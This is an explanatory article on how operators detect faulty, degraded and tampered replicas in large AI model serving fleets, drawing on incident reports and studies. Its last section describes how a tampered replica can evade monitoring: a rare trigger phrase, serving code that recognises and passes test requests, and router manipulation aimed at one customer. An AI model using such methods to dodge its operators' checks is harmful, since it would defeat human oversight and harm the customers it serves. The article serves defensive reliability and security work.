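# Detecting tampered and faulty replicas in AI serving fleets

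## How AI models are served and checked at scale

Companies that offer large language models to the public run many copies of each model. A *replica* is one running copy, together with the machine or group of chips that runs it. A *fleet* is all the replicas that an operator runs behind a common entry point. Each user's question goes to one replica, and the user normally doesn't know which. The choice of replica makes little difference when all of them work properly. But chips wear out, software updates introduce bugs, and someone with access may alter a copy on purpose, so a few replicas may give worse answers than the rest without anyone noticing at first. To find them, an operator can have one monitor judge each replica or combine reports from several checkers into a verdict.

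Failures are routine in large serving fleets. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of traffic on one inference platform, which handled 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models across 875,921 serving instances. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster of about 150 replicas, or about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes.

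### The path of one request

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how Microsoft serves AI models. An API gateway receives each request, and a load balancer uses health probes and information about free capacity to choose where to send it. An inference engine at that destination, the program that runs the model, then computes the answer on accelerator chips such as graphics processors (GPUs).

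Free capacity is only one consideration in choosing a machine for a request. An engine keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed in a KV cache, so a follow-up question runs faster on the machine that holds them. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that balancing by load alone can scatter one program's successive calls across machines, while routing by cache risks overloading some of them. Sending a user back to the same machine also concentrates harm on that user if the machine is faulty or wrong for the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Because routing was "sticky", a user whose request had gone to one of these servers was likely to reach the same server with the next request.

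*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps in Alibaba's engine, which processes hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. The front end splits the prompt into tokens and sends them to the selected worker. The worker processes the prompt (the prefill phase), then generates the answer token by token (the decode phase). As it generates them, the front end turns the new tokens back into text and streams the text to the user.

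Each pass through the model uses its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model responds. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so a replica often spans several. The result of a pass is a list of *logits*, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

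and draws the next token at random from them, which is the step called *sampling*. The *temperature* $T$ sets how often the draw departs from the top-scoring token. With three candidate tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the engine simply takes the top token. A *seed* is the starting number for the random number generator: the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same draw.

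*Numerical precision* is the number of bits that the chips use for each number in the calculation, commonly 16 or 32. *Quantization* stores the weights, and sometimes the intermediate values, in fewer bits (often 8 or 4), which saves memory and time but reduces accuracy somewhat. Changing either one shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the two answers diverge from that token on. Two healthy replicas can therefore return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a difference in wording alone does not prove a fault.

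### The states of a replica

A *stopped* replica has crashed or hung and returns nothing. Its chips work in step, so one failed worker can halt all of them. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues note that most engine failures raise no hardware error code. The engine process hangs, runs out of memory or hits an exception while the GPU remains usable.

A *slow* replica still works, but too slowly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports such "fail-slow" machines in a model-training cluster. These machines may not emit an error code, and operators recognised them only after noticing that some sessions ran slower than others.

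When a replica is *degraded in quality*, its answers arrive on time and are well formed, but they are worse on average. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common-sense reasoning test by nearly 30%. The engine raised no error or warning, and developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem.

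A *silently wrong* replica gives mostly correct answers but gets some results wrong without raising an error. A chip that occasionally miscalculates can cause this. Grading enough answers will expose a replica that is worse on average, but an occasional wrong result may barely change the average, so finding it can require checking the individual computation.

A *tampered* replica is one whose weights, code, settings or prompt someone changed without authority. It may behave normally on every request a tester thinks to send. This is one reason for interest in attestation, a hardware-backed, signed statement of which software a machine has loaded.

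These states overlap, and only the first is reliably obvious. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash. Engineers call a fault a gray failure when users experience it but the system's own failure detector does not detect it.

### One bad replica or a shared fault

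Suppose a fleet has 150 replicas that share traffic equally, and each answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly. If one replica falls to 60%, the fleet's average falls by 0.2 points, too small a change to notice, but comparing the replicas with one another exposes the fault at once. If a bad update takes all 150 down to 60%, the average falls by 30 points, but comparing the replicas doesn't help because they all have the same score. Only an outside standard will reveal the fault, such as the previous version's score or a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the model and its settings.

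Anthropic had a fault shared across replicas in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. The inference layer was unaffected, so searching for a replica that behaved differently from the others would have found nothing. To investigate the prompt instruction, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation then showed a 3% drop.

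Some faults affect every replica of one hardware type or in one server pool, but not the rest of the fleet. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, for example, came from a misconfiguration of its servers that use Google's TPU chips. Replicas within the affected group can produce matching outputs that differ from those of other replicas, so whether an operator detects the fault can depend on which replicas it compares.

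### Checkers and their errors

A *checker* is anything that examines a replica and reports on its health. It can be a probe, a test, a client, another replica or a person. A *health report* is a checker's result for one replica, given either as a score or as "healthy" or "unhealthy". A checker is a *single monitor* if its report alone decides what happens to the replica. An *aggregator* combines several health reports into one verdict.

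The *miss rate* is the share of bad replicas that a checker or aggregator classifies as healthy. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good replicas that it classifies as unhealthy. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when faults are rare. Suppose 10 replicas in a fleet of 1,000 are bad, and a checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It flags 9 of the 10 bad replicas and about 20 of the 990 good ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged replicas are bad.

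For a checker that gives scores, the operator must choose a threshold, and a stricter one misses fewer bad cases but raises more false alarms. *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. For example, suppose two bad replicas get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four good ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad replica has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of one bad and one good replica, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not account for how rare bad replicas are, so a checker with a high AUC can still overwhelm its operator with false alarms.

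### The ordinary checks

The check that uses the fewest resources is the *liveness probe*, a periodic test of whether a program is still running. Microsoft and Alibaba both manage their serving machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system with such probes built in. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the default is to probe every ten seconds, allow one second for an answer, and restart the program after three failures in a row. A readiness probe works the same way, except that on failure Kubernetes stops sending the program traffic instead of restarting it. When the probe is a web request, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as success whatever the reply contains, so a replica that produces gibberish will still pass.

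A *test request* goes further because it makes the model run. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, this check sends a minimal prompt to a worker that has gone ten seconds without successful activity. NVIDIA's *Health Check Reference* lists a three-second timeout for the reply, after which the software marks the worker as not ready. According to NVIDIA's *Observability Architecture*, the check is meant to verify that the inference path still completes. It does not grade the answer. The feature is off by default, and when it is on, ordinary traffic suppresses it, so a busy replica that returns fluent nonsense receives no test requests.

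*Error and latency counters* use real traffic. Alibaba's operators watch error rates, response times, queue lengths and rejected requests. Guo and colleagues followed one Alibaba service for about 80 days, and its error rate stayed below 0.01% on nearly all of the later days. Of the requests that failed, 40.9% failed because a worker was unreachable, a connection broke or a call timed out. Execution errors and missed deadlines made up another 34.6%, and shortages of memory or capacity 19.4%. These failures are all visible, but a wrong answer that arrives normally counts as a success. Alibaba therefore has optional monitors that look for repeated token patterns and looping tool calls in completed requests.

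Latency is harder to interpret than an error count, because a healthy replica with a long job can look just like a slow one. *LatencyPrism* (2026) points out that computing time depends heavily on the lengths of the prompt and answer and on what the cache already holds, so fixed alarm thresholds fail.

The most direct check for bad answers is a *quality evaluation*, in which the operator asks the model a set of questions and grades the replies. It is also the most expensive check and the noisiest. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the score has a standard error of about two percentage points, and running those questions on each of 150 replicas takes 30,000 answers per round. Operators have usually evaluated a new version before release and then monitored it on a small share of traffic. Anthropic did both in 2025, but its evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.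 The company concluded that it should run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Microsoft's severe incidents of 2025

Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's inference service from April to June 2025. The incidents were rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4. Five engineers sorted them into four classes of root cause. A second labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first in about 90% of cases.

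| Root cause | Incidents | Share | Most common forms within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | wrong deployment templates (26%), bad machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | wrong or missing request headers (81%), invalid outputs (19%) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | problems during rollouts (33%) |

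Automatic alerts caught 115 of the incidents, about 74%, before customers reported them. There were also 115 incidents, not necessarily the same ones, that appeared as HTTP 500, the generic web code for an internal server error. Ranganathan and colleagues take the number of these errors as evidence of gaps in monitoring, since the service was still routing requests to engines that could not serve them. About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, but an endpoint usually has several replicas behind it, so that figure does not show how often one bad replica was the cause.

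The study's selection of high-severity incidents leaves out most of what makes faulty replicas hard to find. Its error-code counts add up to 156, the total number of incidents, so every incident carried an error code. Only about five incidents involved invalid outputs. One case in the study suggests that bad output counts as severe when it causes errors elsewhere, since malformed speech output broke parsing in downstream software, which then returned server errors. An answer that is merely worse than it should be comes back with a success code and is unlikely to lead to a high-severity ticket. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that their scope may under-represent less severe signals.

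For the same reason, the 74% does not imply a miss rate of 26%. It is a share of detected incidents only. A true miss rate would also have to count undetected faults, which an incident database cannot include.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and broader study of Microsoft's services, covering June 2020 to February 2024. It classed 14.5% of high-severity incidents as invalid inference, which users often discovered themselves. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents of all severities, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap may reflect immaturity, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. But in August 2025, Anthropic's users also noticed problems before its monitoring detected them. They began complaining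 early in the month, but the company at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers.

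## Failures that ordinary health checks miss

Every health check tests only part of a system, so a fault elsewhere can hurt users for weeks while the check keeps passing. Engineers at Microsoft studied such incidents in Azure, the company's cloud service, and in 2017 proposed a definition that covers them.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) starts from a simple model in which a *system* provides a service to an *application*, which can be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a *reactor* acts on that information, for example by restarting a machine. In an AI fleet, the observer might be a liveness probe, the reactor Kubernetes, and the application a customer's coding tool.

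A system experiences a gray failure when at least one application observes that it is unhealthy while the observer observes that it is healthy. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch *differential observability*. Crossing the two observations gives four cases:

| | Application observes a healthy system | Application observes an unhealthy system |
|---|---|---|
| Observer observes a healthy system | No failure, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
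| Observer observes an unhealthy system | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other evident failure |

In one type of failure on Azure, a fault such as a driver bug broke the network connection of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on shared hardware. The customer's programs could not reach anything, but Azure's compute manager still received a regular heartbeat. An agent on the host computer collected the heartbeat through local calls, which bypassed the broken connection, and forwarded it to the manager. In one such incident, a virtual machine's network traffic dropped shortly after Azure moved it to another host, yet the manager kept recording it as healthy except when the user rebooted it.

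In a crash, both the application and the observer detect the fault, so the reactor steps in. In a false alarm, the observer reports a fault that affects no application, which leads to an unnecessary restart. A gray failure does more harm the longer it lasts, because nothing inside the system prompts a repair. Whether a fault counts as gray also depends on the checks in place. If the compute manager had tested the external network, the same driver bug would have been an ordinary failure.

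Safeguards that customers build themselves can miss the same failures. Many companies put a gateway between their software and several model providers, so that traffic can move to another provider when one fails. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that such a gateway switches providers only when it receives an error. If a provider returns a valid response with worse content, the gateway logs a success and keeps using that provider.

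Gray failures often change over time. Huang and colleagues give the example of a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up memory because it fails to release it. At first the leak has no noticeable effect. Then applications slow down while the failure detector still finds nothing wrong, and finally the machine crashes and the failure is detected. Automatic repair at that point can make matters worse. In one Azure incident, a storage server had almost run out of capacity, but a bug kept this from being reported to the storage manager, which continued to send it data. The server crashed and rebooted, still short of capacity, and received more data. After several rounds, a failure detector took the server out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers until they failed in the same way. Restarting a replica that has a wrong setting doesn't help either, because it will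 load the same setting again.

Redundancy gives less protection against gray failures than against crashes. If a network switch stops, traffic takes another path, but if it silently drops a few packets, traffic keeps flowing through it. Suppose each of $m$ calls goes to one of $n$ components at random. The chance that at least one call reaches a particular faulty component is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m.$$

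Huang and colleagues apply this formula to network switches, but it also fits an AI agent that calls a model many times during one task. With one bad replica among 150 and 100 calls per task, 49% of tasks reach the bad replica at least once, even though it handles only 0.7% of calls. With sticky routing, which sends all of a task's calls to the same replica, only 0.7% of tasks reach the bad one, but it answers every call in those tasks.

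Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on their experience at Azure, but give no count. They recommend tracking several vital signs instead of one heartbeat and sending probes that resemble real use. Both have limits, since frequent probes add load to a system that may already be degraded, and a cloud provider cannot know how every customer uses its service.

### Hardware that miscalculates without an error

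*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result that defective hardware computes without raising an error. If the result leads to a plausible answer, the operator's observer reports the system as healthy and the user sees no problem, whereas the customer in the virtual machine case knew that something was wrong. By the 2017 definition, the corruption isn't even a gray failure until an application detects it.

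These errors are hard to reproduce because a defect usually matters only under particular conditions. If a wire inside a multiplier is stuck at 0, for example, only multiplications that should put a 1 on it can go wrong, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Heat or low voltage can also slow the signals in a marginal circuit until one arrives too late for the chip's clock, so a chip may pass a test when cool and fail under load. Chips also wear out, so a single test at installation is not enough. Meta notes in a July 2025 engineering post that a device may begin to fail computational checks only after months of use.

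Meta puts the frequency of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for "soft errors", the passing bit flips that cosmic rays can cause. It attributes the increase to the density of circuits in modern accelerators. Meta's post gives no time period for the new figure and does not break it down by chip type, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, it implies that operators of a medium-sized fleet should expect the problem. If 150 replicas use eight chips each and one chip in a thousand is defective, the fleet has 1.2 defective chips on average and a 70% chance of having at least one.

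Meta uses three detectors, which differ mainly in how much they interrupt normal work:

- *Fleetscanner* runs directed tests on a machine during maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade or a repair. It takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. A defect that appears at a random moment therefore waits three to four weeks on average for its next test, and the test may still miss it.
- *Ripple* runs much shorter tests, lasting milliseconds to seconds, alongside the machine's ordinary work. It covers the fleet in days.
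- *Hardware Sentinel* runs no tests. It analyses the exceptions that applications raise in the operating system's kernel and looks for ones that cluster on a particular processor core.

According to Meta, Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing-based methods by 41% across architectures, applications and data centres. The post does not define the measure, so the 41% may or may not refer to the number of defective devices found. Hardware Sentinel has the advantage of analysing real workloads, which exercise far more combinations of data and temperature than any test suite. But it can detect corruption only if the corruption causes an exception at least occasionally. It would miss a chip that only replaces one plausible number with another, which is a reason to keep running the tests as well, and Meta runs all three methods together.

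For AI models, Meta also describes *divergence detection*, which records the normal range of outputs for each neuron in a network and looks for departures from it. This takes a lot of compute, so Meta suggests checking only a sample of the traffic. Large deviations are fairly easy to catch, but tracing small ones to the faulty machine can take hundreds of engineers, and the affected inference cluster stays out of use until they find it.

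In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. In each run, they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 28,000 runs ended in a hang or a detected error, and about 25,000 finished normally with wrong output, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect were silent.

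Software often screens for corruption by looking for infinities and NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. These made up only 1.01% of the roughly 600 million corrupted values. Another 50.68% were zeros, and the remaining 48.31% were ordinary but incorrect numbers. Such a screen would therefore miss about 99% of the corrupted values, though it could catch a larger share of faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them is enough to raise the alarm.

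Of the wrong values that were neither zero nor special, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier work on ordinary processors. Software resilience tests commonly flip one random bit, so they don't represent GPU faults well. Flips were also more common in a number's low-order bits than in its high-order bits. Flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit number changes its value by about one part in ten million. Two healthy machines can differ by that much through rounding, so a fault of that size is almost impossible to recognise from a single answer.

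The corrupted values occurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 places, because a GPU processes data in groups that share circuitry. Faults in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output from one of the chip's processing units, while faults in the arithmetic circuits corrupted less. Tung and colleagues suggest that the regular spacing could help software locate a fault.

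The simulation covers permanent defects in a cut-down chip that runs simple programs, but real chips also have intermittent faults. The large share of zeros is partly due to the set-up, because the output memory kept its initial zeros when a fault cancelled an operation. In a serving engine that reuses memory without clearing it, the same fault would leave old data behind, which is harder to spot than a block of zeros.

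### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

Software faults can be just as hard to detect. The degradation that Anthropic's users noticed in August 2025 came from three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Began | Models | Platforms | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own; far fewer cases on Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI | Fix deployed from September 4, complete on September 18 |
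| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (to August 28), Sonnet 4 (to September 2) | Anthropic's own | Rolled back September 2 |
| Top-k compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing error initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine and unrelated change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. According to Anthropic, about 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during this period. On Bedrock, the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because routing was sticky, some users noticed far more bad answers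 than others, and their reports contradicted each other.

The corrupted output came from the misconfigured TPU servers, where a performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in generated code.

The top-k bug had a longer history. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's servers discard improbable ones, keeping only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting tokens by probability across several chips, and the servers used a fast approximate method to find the top ones (the "top-k" operation). In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped when the temperature was zero, and they added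 a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program ranked different tokens first.

In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the first is dropped, the engine chooses between the other two with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so a token that should be chosen 6% of the time is chosen 60% of the time. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before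 or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and small initial deployments called canaries. It says these missed the bugs partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token may not change the final score. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls made the failures harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

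The routing error would have been difficult to detect from average accuracy. Suppose misrouting reduced accuracy on some test from 90% to 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, and an evaluation needs more than 560,000 questions for that drop to be twice the standard error. At the 16% peak, the drop is 1.6 points and about 1,400 questions are enough, but only if the test questions pass through the same router as users' requests. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would show no drop. A canary deployment could also miss the bug, because it exposes a change to a little traffic for a short time, and this bug did most of its damage after a later change caused it to affect more requests.

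Details in the user reports helped to separate the three causes. Anthropic rolled back the change on Opus 3 after receiving reports consistent with the top-k bug, and rolled it back on Sonnet 4 as well, although it could not reproduce the bug there. But detection through user reports was slow. More than three weeks passed between the first bug and the spike in complaints on August 29, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with that day's load balancing change.

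Besides moving quality evaluations onto its production systems, Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones. It added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for debugging user feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. The exact operation and the character tests address known faults. Continuous evaluation in production is the only one of these measures that could plausibly catch a new kind of fault early, and its power depends on the number of questions used.

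Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 were discovered in much the same way. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce them at first. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, partly because it affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not, so a stronger reviewer might have caught it before it reached any server.

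### Two faults found by other means in 2026

*Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of a technical post by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, recounts that users of the company's GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in a standard environment. It appeared only when they imitated production conditions and increased the load, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was a timing conflict in which the engine reused KV cache memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it.

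Zhipu's engine speeds up generation with *speculative decoding*, in which a draft method that takes little compute proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them and keeps those it accepts. Engineers noticed that the main model rejected most proposals when the cache held the wrong data, and accepted nearly all of them when it had fallen into repetition, because its next words were so predictable. Zhipu built a monitor that stops an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96. The monitor checks each request as it runs, without needing a reference answer. It presumably also stops some legitimate answers, such as a long and repetitive file that a user asked for, and the summary gives no false alarm rate.

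In the other case, the cloud company Cloudflare learned of the fault from an outsider. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference engine. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), Cloudflare had configured the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the machines that process prompts held only 681,280. The company knew about the gap and assumed that SGLang would reject prompts too long for the cache. Instead, between August 27 and September 9, 155 answers to such prompts could have contained text from other customers' requests.

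Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes, but *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) notes that the faulty answers came with no error message. An external security researcher, Gadi Evron of Knostic, reported the problem through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme on September 8, and the company fixed it the next day. A routine test request would never have found this fault because it uses a short prompt, and the fault appeared only with prompts several times as long as the first volume of *War and Peace*.

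### A replica that is slightly worse on one kind of prompt

Cloudflare's fault affected only one kind of prompt, but anyone who read an affected answer closely could tell that something was badly wrong. A subtler fault is harder to fit into the 2017 definition. Suppose legal questions make up 2% of traffic, and one replica in a fleet of 150 answers 80% of them correctly instead of the usual 90% but is normal on everything else.

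The operator's observer will almost certainly report that the replica is healthy. Its overall accuracy is down by only 0.2 points, and a general test of 200 questions would contain about four legal ones. A test with 200 legal questions would probably reveal the fault, since the ten-point gap is several times the standard error. But the operator doesn't know which kind of prompt to test. Testing 50 kinds of prompt with 200 questions each on all 150 replicas takes 1.5 million answers per round.

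Routing determines whether any application observes the fault. If requests go to replicas at random, a user's error rate on legal questions rises from 10% to about 10.07%, which nobody can notice. The fault is then not a gray failure under the definition, even though the replica gives wrong answers that a healthy one would not. With sticky routing, a lawyer assigned to the faulty replica who asks 20 questions gets four wrong answers on average instead of two. If the lawyer complains after four or more errors, the chance of a complaint is 59%, and the same fault counts as a gray failure.

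A lawyer on a healthy replica will also get four or more wrong answers 13% of the time. With one such user on each of the 150 replicas, the healthy ones produce about 20 complaints on average and the bad one 0.6, so about 3% of complaints point to the real fault. Those 20 complaints would also count as gray failures under a literal reading of the definition, because in each case an application observes an unhealthy system and the observer does not. Huang and colleagues allow for false alarms by the observer but not by applications. This mattered little in their setting, where an application's evidence was a failed disk operation or a long delay. With language models, even a healthy system gives some bad answers, so an observation of poor health has to mean that quality is below an agreed standard by more than chance would explain.

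A single user rarely has enough answers to show that, but many users together may, if the operator knows which replica or type of hardware produced each answer. OpenAI did something close to this in October 2025, after public complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown an immediate problem. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had run the model, and was soon examining more than 100 reports a day. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained statistical models to relate users' hourly retention to the hardware, software version, time of day and other factors.

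The evaluations showed slight performance problems on some older hardware, and the retention analysis gave this some support. OpenAI removed that hardware from the fleet but did not publish the size of the difference. It found no single large fault behind the complaints. Some of the perceived decline had other causes, such as a feature that summarises long conversations to free up space, which makes the model less accurate when used repeatedly. The team also found a bug in how the engine restricts token choice, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence. That bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but a user could recognise it from one example, such as Korean in an English answer. Engineers could detect the slightly weaker hardware only by comparing whole groups of machines.

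## Deliberate tampering and what attestation can prove

The faults described so far were accidents. Someone who alters a replica on purpose can choose when the fault appears and hide it from the checks.

Suppose a tampered replica answers normally unless the prompt contains a phrase that appears in one in a million ordinary requests. If the operator sends it 200 test questions drawn from ordinary traffic, there is a 0.02% chance that one of them contains the phrase. After a year of daily tests, the chance is only 7%. If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody else would ever type, testing on ordinary questions will not reveal the tampering. Cloudflare's cache fault also needed an unusual prompt, but nobody had chosen that condition to avoid detection.

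An attacker who controls the serving code can also hide the tampering from tests by making the code handle test requests correctly. These requests are often easy to recognise because they come from one account, arrive at fixed intervals or use the same minimal prompt every time. Some attacks, such as copying customers' prompts or stealing passwords, don't change the answers, so grading the answers cannot expose them.

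### What an attacker can alter

Whether a change affects one replica or all of them depends mostly on where the attacker makes it.

| Target | Change that affects one replica | Change that affects many or all |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk | Altering one machine's local copy | Altering the shared store from which replicas load |
| Weights in memory | Altering the memory of the chips that run it | Repeating the attack on each machine |
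| Serving code | Replacing a file on one machine | Altering a package or software image that every machine installs |
| System prompt | Altering a prompt stored on one machine | Altering the central prompt that accompanies every request |
| Routing and settings | Altering one machine's settings | Altering the shared configuration or the router |

Altered weights in a shared store don't reach every replica at once, because a running replica keeps the weights it loaded earlier. Suppose 150 replicas have 46 restarts a day between them, as in NVIDIA's Dynamo cluster, and each restart reloads the weights. If the restarts fall at random, about 26% of the replicas have the altered weights after a day and 88% after a week. Comparing replicas with one another can expose the change while only some of them have it, but not once they all do, because they then match again.

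An attacker who has tampered with one replica can also do harm by changing the routing, without altering any other replica. With random routing, the tampered replica receives a small share of everyone's requests, including the operator's tests. An attacker who also controls the router can send it one customer's requests and nothing else.

### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports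 that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's code review process for prompt changes.

The prompt belonged to the bot that answers questions on the social network X, so every replica that served the bot presumably received the same text. Comparing those replicas would not have exposed the tampering, and a check of the weights would have found them intact. People noticed the tampering because it was crude and the replies were public. An instruction to slant answers only when somebody asked about one particular company could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

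xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and after the May incident it published its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now read the approved prompt, but publication alone doesn't show them which prompt the servers are using. The operator can check that directly by comparing the text that reaches the model with the approved version.

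### A malicious release of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used software library that routes requests to different model providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM confirmed that the releases were unauthorised. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the malicious code to the published packages and did not find it in the project's source code on GitHub, so a customer could have read all of that source code and still installed the malware.

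The malware stole cloud credentials, login keys and Kubernetes secrets. Trend Micro (2026) credits its discovery to a bug that made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. According to Integrity360 (2026), the second malicious version appeared at 10:52 UTC, researchers at FutureSearch found the problem 56 minutes later when their system crashed, and PyPI blocked further downloads at 13:38. In the meantime, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

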